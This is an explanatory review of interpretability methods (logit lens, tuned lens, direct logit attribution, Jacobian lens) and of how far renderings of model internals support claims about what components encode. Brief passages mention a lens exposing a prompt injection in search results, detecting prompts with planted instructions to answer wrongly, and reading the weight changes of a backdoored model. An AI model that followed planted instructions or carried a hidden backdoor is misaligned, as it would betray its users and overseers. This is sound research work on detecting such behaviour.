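# Rendering a Model's Internal Components as Text or Images to Test Interpretability Claims

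## What a rendering is and which claims it is meant to support

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not decide what the numbers inside the trained network will stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to find this out after training. Its researchers often render an internal component of the network, such as a neuron, which means turning it into something a person can read or look at, such as a list of words, a sentence or a picture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an early example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualized the filters of a network that classified photographs, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the later ones.

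Papers usually use a rendering to support a claim about what a component "encodes". That word can mean at least four different things, and how well the rendering supports the claim depends on the meaning.

### The parts that researchers render

Most of these components are parts of transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, every layer computes a vector called an activation, which is an ordered list of usually several thousand numbers.

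The layers share a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself. The terms in brackets are what the two parts of each layer add. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

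Early researchers tried to interpret neurons, the single units of a network. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers have shifted their attention to directions. A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations, thought to represent one property, and the product h·v measures how far an activation h extends along it. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions, and projecting an activation onto it keeps only the part that lies inside. Researchers find some directions by comparing activations on texts with and without a property. They find others by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

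### From component to meaning in four steps

*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, uses a small example to show how a rendering is made. It gives Gemma 3, an open language model, the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and examines the layers before the answer.

1. The researcher isolates a component. In the demonstration it is the residual stream at layers 15 to 30. The chosen piece may be the wrong unit: SAE features, for instance, are only one of several ways to divide up the same activations, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out.
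2. The researcher passes the component through a decoder, which maps it to the output. Here the decoder is the model's own output layer, a technique with the name "logit lens". Elsewhere it is a fitted linear map, an optimizer that searches for the input that most excites a neuron (feature visualization), or a second trained model that writes a sentence or generates an image from a subspace. A decoder can add content that the component never held.
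3. The researcher chooses which outputs to show. The article prints the top eight tokens at each layer, 128 in all. Among so many candidates, a few can look apt by luck.
4. The researcher reads a meaning off the output. "Spider" and "legs" come into view after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29, and it is natural to conclude that the model first identified the animal and then recalled its legs. The reader may have supplied the meaning, as happened in topic modelling, where, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recall, labels gave sense to arbitrary clusters.

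### Four claims about one component

Suppose that somebody writes that a component encodes property X. The sentence can carry any of these claims:

- Response: the component's activation changes when X is in the input.
- Recoverability: from the component alone, one can tell whether X was in the input.
- Control: changing the component changes X in the output.
- Use: the model relies on the component for X in its ordinary operation.

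A neuron can respond to something without that thing being recoverable from the neuron's value. If a neuron fires for France, cheese and bicycle races, a high value does not show which of the three was present. The reverse also occurs. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded from the remaining cells taken together after the experimenters had excluded the individually selective ones.

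The usual test of recoverability is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict X from activations. For years, researchers were confused about what a good probe score shows. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists several conclusions they had drawn from one, including that the representation was of good quality and that the information was easy to extract. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. The same limit applies to word lists. Barez and colleagues hold that the tokens a logit lens produces represent, at most, information recoverable from the activation. A picture that strongly excites a neuron shows something the neuron responds to. Producing a word list or a picture changes nothing in the running model, so neither can show what a component controls or whether the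 model uses the information in it.

For control, researchers need a causal intervention: they change an activation inside the running model and measure what happens to the output. Three kinds recur throughout the literature. For a direction v of length one they look like this:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes the component: h becomes h − (h·v)v.
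- Patching takes the corresponding part from a run on another input, with activation h′: h becomes h + (h′·v − h·v)v.

A successful intervention on a direction does not by itself show that the model uses that direction. Suppose a researcher finds a direction v in the middle layers of a language model, renders it, gets the words "France", "French", "Paris" and "Lyon", and labels it "France". Across a thousand passages, the dot product h·v of the activation h with v is higher whenever the text is about France, so the direction responds to France. A threshold on h·v separates these passages from passages about other countries almost without error, so France is recoverable. Adding a large multiple of v makes the model bring up France whatever the question, so the direction gives control. But when someone asks for the capital of France, attention carries the information from the word "France"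 to the end of the question along other directions, and later layers turn it into "Paris" without using v, so the model still answers "Paris" when v is ablated.

Steering can work on such a direction simply because the added vector is large. Suppose v overlaps slightly with the row of the unembedding matrix that scores the token "France", with a product of 0.05. In ordinary text about France, h·v is around 2, so v adds 0.1 to that token's score. This raises its odds against any other token by about a tenth and hardly ever changes the output. If the researcher steers with α = 100, the score rises by 5 (again leaving out the rescaling) and the odds by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150. The model does start talking about France, but the steering has made its output depend on v, which it hardly did before.

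Joshi and colleagues note that a steering vector that shifts a model's behaviour can be used to control it, but the vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that would work, or exploit a shortcut that has little to do with the model's natural computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarises the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". "Attributed" means that a few components account for most of an effect, possibly because they matter for producing fluent text of any kind.

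Something close to the France case happened in a real model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages that didn't name the language they were written in. They then asked it to name the language, to answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), to continue the passage, or to detect a sentence in a foreign language. For a Spanish passage, their method for rendering activations as words produced "Spanish" at similar rates in all four tasks. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". On essentially every trial across eight passages, the answers to the first two tasks changed to match the new language. The named language became French, for example, and the famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.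 The other two tasks barely changed. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

The word was equally readable throughout, so its presence in the readout (the ranked list of tokens) could not show where the model used it. A claim that the model uses the word therefore has to name a task. When the model continues a Spanish text in Spanish, it obviously uses the fact that the text is Spanish, but it must get that fact from somewhere other than the direction the researchers swapped. In a companion experiment, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width while no number words appeared in the readout. They appeared once the researchers asked how long the line was. A readout without the relevant words is thus poor evidence that a network lacks a piece of information.

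Ablation can also mislead, by making a component seem more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in the brain, singing breaks down at once, but a permanent lesion in the same place causes only temporary trouble, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. In language models, ablation more often understates a component's importance. After researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. In the invented France case, we know the wiring. In a real model, if the answer stayed the same after ablation, we couldn't tell whether v had no effect or other components had compensated for its loss.

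Published papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and the figure depends on how the annotators ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors may use out of habit. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to young terminology than to unreliable findings. Papers also define "feature" differently. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition, so a direction cannot be called a feature until someone has intervened on it. In work on SAEs, a feature is any direction the autoencoder has learned.

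### Why renderings persuade

Renderings are appealing partly because they are concrete, turning an activation of a few thousand decimals into something like the word "spider". They also take little work compared with other methods in the field. The logit lens requires no fitting, and *J-Space* notes that lenses of this family need no human labels for concepts, since each direction comes with a word from the model's own vocabulary. A probe needs labelled examples of every property it is meant to detect. Interventions take even more work, and Joshi and colleagues mention the many separate experiments and the human annotation of outputs that they require.

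None of these advantages has much to do with whether the reading is correct. *J-Space* notes that its own list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer. Most readers would also have accepted a list containing "silk", "insect" or "web". Nobody had said beforehand which words would count against the interpretation, so the list did not test it. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that papers more generally tend to show how understandable their outputs are and less often check how faithful they are to the model, which rewards persuasive explanations. They also criticize authors for picking their examples and leaving out failures and coverage statistics.

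### Suggesting a hypothesis and confirming one

A rendering can be an excellent source of ideas even when it is weak evidence. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the work of Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic's invitation. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), he considers their lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less so for validating them. He was particularly impressed by a case in which Claude had received suspicious search results and the lens showed words for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. He also expects false positives and would like to see data on how often they occur.

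That rate matters much less for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. If only two of ten leads are good, a researcher who follows up all ten has still used the time well, but one who reports all ten as findings has published eight errors. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for probes, which they recommend for generating hypotheses to investigate causally but advise against using as support for a causal hypothesis.

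The words that suggested a label cannot also test it, so confirmation begins with a prediction that could turn out false. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation the component performs, then derive where an intervention should have an effect and which later quantities should or should not change. For example, if the model uses the direction "France" for questions about the country, replacing it with a matching direction "Italy" should change Paris to Rome and French to Italian, while leaving the answer to an arithmetic problem unchanged.

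The prediction then needs a suitable comparison, and Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how easy it is to choose one that is too weak. They tested whether language models that had been given a cue to the answer of a multiple-choice question draw on it again when they explain their choice. The cue was a planted sentence naming a wrong option, and it made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In the most favourable case, a fitted direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Intervening on this direction also had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, in all three repetitions. Many researchers would have stopped at this comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, so that it could carry no information about which option the sentence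 had named. Intervening on that direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

Eftekharizadeh counts only the effect of the real intervention minus the effect of its scrambled version, and fixes the site, the controls and the decision rule before looking at the test data. An intervention must pass the control to support a claim that the model uses the information, but passing is not sufficient to establish that claim. Failing means that use is "not established" for that intervention at that place and strength, since another subspace, a nonlinear code or some component outside the tested set could still carry the information.

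## Reading activations with the model's own output layer

The list containing "spider" and "legs" came from the logit lens, the simplest method for turning a language model's activations into words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who published it in 2020. Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output layer to activations from the middle of the network and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer, layer by layer.

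The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ, at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization, which rescales an activation to a standard size. The model itself does this only after the last layer.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the token scores.
4. Rank the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

As a formula,

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

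where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. The model's actual output differs only because the layers after ℓ have added their updates F to the residual stream:

output = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L))

Using the logit lens therefore amounts to setting all remaining updates to zero. This approximation is usually reasonable near the end of the network, where little is left to add, but in early layers it leaves out most of the computation.

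A probe can give a correct answer because it has learned the task itself. The logit lens needs no fitting, so its correct answers cannot arise this way. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, considers a good logit lens result much more informative than a good probe score.

### Projecting weights into the vocabulary

Steps 3 and 4 work on any vector of the right length, including the weights of the network, which stay the same whatever the input. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this to read the MLP layers. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

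MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

in which the input x determines only the weights m_i. Leaving out normalization, each vector adds m_i (w_t · v_i) to the score of token t, where w_t is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Ranking the tokens by w_t · v_i shows which words the vector promotes whenever its weight is positive.

Geva and colleagues sampled ten vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's thirty highest-ranked tokens. One GPT-2 vector's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The students could assign 37 percent of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55 percent in the Wikipedia model. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the shares were 16 and 23 percent, so people looking for patterns in meaningless lists evidently find partial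 ones fairly often. Patterns of meaning, such as mammals, distinguish real vectors from random ones better. They covered 25 percent of the tokens for real GPT-2 vectors and 4 percent for random ones.

The complete output of an MLP layer was much harder to read than the individual vectors that add up to it. In GPT-2, only 12 percent of the output's top tokens fitted a pattern other than function words and punctuation. A sum of readable vectors is therefore not always readable. Some of the individual vectors were still useful for changing the model's text. Geva and colleagues made GPT-2's text almost 50 percent less toxic by increasing the weights of ten of them.

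*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all the weights, including those of attention. For an attention head, one of the several units that make up an attention layer, the projection scores every pair of tokens by roughly how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. The printed examples were chosen more selectively than those in the earlier study. Dar and colleagues picked a few heads by hand out of 384, and they drew their MLP examples from the roughly 5 percent of cases in which the word lists for a unit's input and output weights overlapped substantially.

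A better test was to fine-tune GPT-2 to classify film reviews and project the resulting changes in its weights. Randomly sampled changes often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", except in the MLP vectors v_i and the output weights of attention. These weights write into the residual stream, so one would expect the projection to work best on them. Dar and colleagues call the exception curious but do not explain it.

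### Paris read as "river"

The logit lens works on an activation only if the layer stores a concept along the same direction the output uses for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that nothing in a transformer guarantees this. Only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix, and earlier layers can use whatever directions suit later computation.

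Imagine a model with two-dimensional activations and only two tokens, whose unembedding vectors are

Paris = (1, 0) and river = (0, 1).

Suppose that layer ℓ stores Paris along (0, 1), and that later layers rotate the activation by a quarter turn, to (1, 0). Leaving out normalization, the scores are as follows:

| | Activation | Score for "Paris" | Score for "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer ℓ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
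| Last layer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

At layer ℓ the logit lens gives "river" a probability of 73 percent, although no part of the model uses this activation to represent a river. The error would be hard to notice because Paris lies on a river, so a reader could easily conclude that the model represented the Seine before Paris. Transformer layers add to the residual stream, so they carry out the rotation by adding (1, −1), which writes "Paris" and removes "river" at the same time.

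Real networks seem to be messier than the toy model, which rotates stored content into place. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine models the size of the smallest GPT-2, of which five converged. Oskin projected what each part of a layer adds into the vocabulary and measured the angle between the result and the model's final scores. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at all twelve layers, so attention contributed almost nothing directly to the answer. The final prediction rose to first place in the readout and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average. In the layers where the answer appeared, a rotation explained only 38 percent of the change, and 64 percent of the resulting state was new. These models mostly produced the answer by adding new content instead of rotating what was already stored.

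If that holds for larger models, a middle-layer readout will more often be a jumble than a consistent mistranslation such as "river" for Paris. The logit lens will still produce a list of tokens, because it cannot return a blank. GPT-2 scores 50,257 tokens with activations of 768 numbers, so practically any activation favours some tokens over others.

Oskin also found a reason why the models' working content stays away from the output directions. Attention averages information across positions, and predictions would blur if they were averaged too. A 10-degree turn towards the output directions, applied to the vectors that attention averages, did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. Without the averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. The mismatch that makes the logit lens fail may therefore be useful to the model.

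### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens could perform badly on the open models of 2023. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read rather than a plausible continuation.

They also found a bias that cannot be seen in any single readout. Over a large amount of text, an unbiased lens should give each token the same average probability as the model does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two average distributions, which would be zero if they were identical, was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Roughly speaking, the lens's probabilities for the tokens the model predicts were 16 to 32 times too low. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. With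 a bias this large, a word can rank high in every text, and someone who sees it in one passage will naturally connect it with that passage.

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. The updates that the logit lens sets to zero are not zero on average, and the directions along which activations vary drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, that is, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

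tuned lens(h_ℓ) = lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, so learning facts that the model hasn't learned would not reduce the loss. Each map starts as the identity, which makes the lens initially the same as the logit lens, and is trained for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each. In the toy model, the ideal A_ℓ is the quarter turn, which changes the readout to "Paris".

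The tuned lens had a much smaller bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tried, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They also used its readouts across layers to detect prompts with a planted instruction to answer wrongly, and detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a statistical distance computed on the raw middle-layer activations did at least as well on eight of the nine, so turning the activations into word probabilities gave little advantage for detection.

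### Testing the tuned lens by intervention

A fitted map might rely on information that happens to predict the output but that the model ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions that matter most to the lens. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f as

σ(v; f) = average KL divergence between f(h) and f(h with v ablated)

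Here f is the tuned lens. The ablation replaces the component along v with its average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could do damage merely by removing a constant value the model relies on. An optimizer finds the direction with the largest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then ablate each direction in the running model and measure how much the final output changes.

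At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that influenced the lens most were generally those that influenced the model most. The rank correlation between the two influences was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model.

A second experiment tested whether the probabilities in the readout and in the model's output shift in the same direction, since both can change a lot and still change differently. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the part of the activation along them with the corresponding part from an unrelated text. The shifts agreed more towards the last layers, and at every layer the agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

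These are good tests of whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions, but they don't show that the readout's top word is already present in the activation.

### Reading ahead

Suppose that a model has read "The capital of France is". A middle layer holds two pieces of information along separate directions, one for France and one for a request for a capital, and a later layer combines them to look up Paris. A single linear map cannot look anything up, but it can add. During training it could learn to turn each direction into scores for the words that tend to follow:

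| | "Paris" | "French" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Request for a capital | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The readout ranks "Paris" first before the model has computed that answer. The lens's training rewards this because "Paris" is the model's final output. The causal tests wouldn't detect the problem either. Ablating the France direction removes "Paris" from the top of both the readout and the model's output, so the two still agree.

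The same training that corrects "river" to "Paris" in one model can make "Paris" appear too early in another, and the readouts look identical in both cases. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that in practice the tuned lens tends to skip to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. With the text about the animal that spins webs, it would probably show "eight" at layers where "spider" is the more useful word. They consider it less useful for inspecting a model's computation than either the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained map with a measured average effect on the output. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the tuned lens as more a way to find out what a model is likely to predict than what it is computing.

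Reading ahead helps when forecasting the output, but it becomes a problem when researchers use the readout to say what happens at a particular layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They applied the tuned lens to four open models and looked at the top token after each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model begins with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in the context.

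The lens could produce this result by itself. When an activation contains little information about the next word, a map trained to match the output does best by predicting common words, even if the model makes no prediction at that point. Gupta and colleagues concluded from checks on the lens that the results reflect the information in early layers. But a fitted map could use that information to make a prediction that the model does not make.

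Their finding about multiple-choice questions is better supported, because they also tested it without the tuned lens. The lens had ranked the valid answers (A, B, C and D) highest by the middle of the network, with the choice among them coming later. Gupta and colleagues then took an activation from a question about the sentiment of a text and patched it into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The change came at about the depth that the lens had indicated.

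### Why the logit lens is still in use

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether the tuned lens improves on the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares the two as guides to where steering works best in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 26 layers. An exhaustive search found the best layer for each of five families of tasks. For four of them, the layer where the logit lens scored highest was the best or nearly the best. The tuned lens succeeded only on geography. For analogies it pointed to layer 21, where steering had 8 percent of the effect it had at layer 24. Although it was the worse guide to steering, the tuned lens recovered more information from some of the middle layers, raising the score on geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70.

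The tuned lens has hardly helped on images. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on the activations for parts of a picture, in language models that receive pictures through a separate image network. It reports the share of readouts that were interpretable, averaged over the layers, for four combinations of models. The tuned lens raised this share by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three. In one of them, it helped in early layers, but the share then fell by 31 to 44 points in late ones.

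The logit lens also remains a common way to decode directions that have no activation of their own. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to translate the differences between a model with a hidden backdoor and the original model into words. They found that when the logit lens already ranked the right word first, the Jacobian lens didn't always improve on the result.

### Direct logit attribution

Researchers often want to know which part of a model produced an answer, and the unembedding matrix offers a quick way to estimate this. Because the final activation is h_0 plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added, the score of token t is a sum as well:

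score_t = (w_t · h_0 + w_t · c_1 + w_t · c_2 + …) / s

Here c_k is what part k added, and s is the factor by which the final normalization divides. In direct logit attribution, w_t · c_k / s counts as part k's contribution to the score of token t. Researchers usually compare two candidate tokens, a and b, so they use (w_a − w_b) · c_k / s as part k's contribution to the difference between the two scores.

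The sum is exact for a given run of the model, but a single term may not equal the net effect of the part it comes from, because later parts take the outputs of earlier ones as input and may change their own outputs in response. If a head adds 1 to the score of "bottom" relative to "top" and later heads respond by subtracting 0.9, the method attributes a full point to the first head, although removing it would change the result by only 0.1.

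Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found such a case in a four-layer model, described in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They measured the share of each component's output that remained in the residual stream at later points as a · b / |b|², where b is the component's output and a is the later stream. For one attention head in the first layer, the share stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it dropped almost to 0. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of the first-layer head's output.

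The six heads might have written the same thing whatever the first head did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues removed the first head's output from what the six heads read, but left it in the stream. With this change, 91 percent of the first head's output survived the third layer's attention step, compared with 12 percent normally, so the six heads were responding to the first one.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the attribution would be misleading, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives the early head substantial credit for the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the input to that head with 300 unrelated texts, the credit stayed the same, so it can't come from the head using the content of the prompt. When they did the same to the four other heads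 with the most credit for each prompt, the credit changed drastically, as it should for heads that use the text.

This is one head in one very small model, and the study doesn't show how common such erasure is in large models. Checking for it takes little work, however. Janiak and colleagues recommend using varied prompts with different correct answers, because a constant contribution like this one tends to cancel out across them. They also recommend adding activation patching to capture indirect effects.

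Direct logit attribution can also miss parts that matter. A head may write something that points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), such a head gets a low score even when the researcher first passes its output through the matrix of a tuned lens, since a linear map doesn't reproduce what the MLP does. The score alone cannot distinguish it from a head that does nothing, and the paper names activation patching as the standard way to tell them apart.

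## Reading activations by their average effect on later words

Training a lens to predict the model's output makes it prone to reading ahead. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also uses one matrix per layer, but each matrix comes from measuring how the rest of the network responds to small changes in an activation, not from training it to predict anything.

Suppose that a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the activation h_(ℓ,t), at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries part of it to later positions. At position t′, which can be t itself or any later one, the final activation shifts by approximately

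(∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every number in the final activation with respect to every number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's own output layer:

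Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix turns this method into the logit lens. In the toy model that stores Paris as (0, 1), the later layers rotate activations by 90 degrees, so J_ℓ is the same rotation, and applying it changes the readout from "river" to "Paris".

In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. They read the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". The readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" at first, "nine" in later layers and "seven" after that. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

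### Why the lens averages

A Jacobian from a single text combines an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word with effects specific to that text. In a question about capitals, strengthening the model's representation of France makes "Paris" more likely, while in a question about cheese it may make "Brie" more likely. Averaging over many texts weakens these specific effects but preserves the effect on "France" and "French", which become more likely in many different contexts. The Jacobian lens should therefore be less likely than a trained lens to show "Paris" before the model has retrieved it.

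The average includes later positions because models often compute information before they use it. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model can already represent basketball at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A lens based only on the next word could easily miss this.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues test how much these choices matter. With as few as 10 texts, the Jacobian lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses, and more texts brought modest gains. They also tried counting only the effect on the same position, counting only the effect on later ones, holding the attention patterns fixed, and taking the median instead of the mean. They found the variants fairly consistent. But in his review, Nanda concludes from the same charts that most of the measured advantage comes from later positions, because the variants restricted to a single position do only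 slightly better than the logit lens.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They used prompts with a known intermediate concept and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the concept was among the top ten tokens:

| Effects included in the average | All six tasks | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
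| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Strongest 20 percent | 22.1 | 16.4 |

Later positions alone were enough for the two-step questions, but across all six tasks both kinds of effect contributed. For the last row, Yan and colleagues kept only the strongest position pairs and treated the others as noise, because they had noticed that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect. The higher count is encouraging, but a lens scores higher whenever it shows the right word in more places, whether or not the model represents the concept in all of them.

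### A direction for every token

Ignoring normalization, the lens's score for token t is v_t · h_ℓ, where v_t is the token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. Each is a direction in activation space for one token, so researchers can also add it to an activation or remove it.

A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the vectors inevitably overlap. Imagine two-dimensional activations and three tokens:

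France = (1, 0), cheese = (0, 1) and Camembert = (0.6, 0.8).

An activation of (1.2, 1.6) is twice the Camembert vector. Its scores are 2 for "Camembert", 1.6 for "cheese" and 1.2 for "France", so a reader may think that the model is representing three things. The activation also equals 1.2 times the France vector plus 1.6 times the cheese vector. The geometry doesn't determine which description is right, but the Camembert description uses one vector instead of two.

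Gurnee and colleagues prefer the shorter description. They define the J-space as the set of all combinations of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually at most 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two such combinations may need more than k vectors.

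The limit of 25 comes from a measurement by Gurnee and colleagues, who added J-lens vectors to the description of an activation until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number was about 25. Together these vectors explained at most 10 percent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. At least by this measure, even a perfectly accurate readout describes a small part of what an activation contains. That part can still greatly affect the model's output, as the same researchers found when they swapped the J-space components of concepts.

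A cluster of related words in the readout may stand for one general idea, so 25 vectors should not be counted as 25 separate thoughts. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The presence of "submarine" does not show that the model was considering submarines. In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any given comma, even counting words that appeared at any of the middle layers.

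The readout also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear because the model has computed how many legs a spider has, or because it is counting eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of some readouts, even in the middle layers, and haven't measured how often this happens.

### What the comparison with other lenses measured

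For their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the text nor the predicted next token. The sets cover two-step questions, associations, other languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes and misspelled words. They scored each lens by how high it ranked the concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets and the tuned lens last. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations and substantial for the other four sets.

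One of their examples asks for the colour of Mars without naming the planet. Numbering the layers from 0 to 100, the three lenses gave these top tokens:

| Lens | Readout |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The tuned lens did worst on rhymes and associations, where it recovered almost nothing. In those prompts, the token right after the position being read was a line break or a full stop, which is what a lens trained to predict the next token will show.

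On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the vector from either of the other lenses.

The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the network. They regard this as a virtue of the Jacobian lens, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best showed the steps leading to it.

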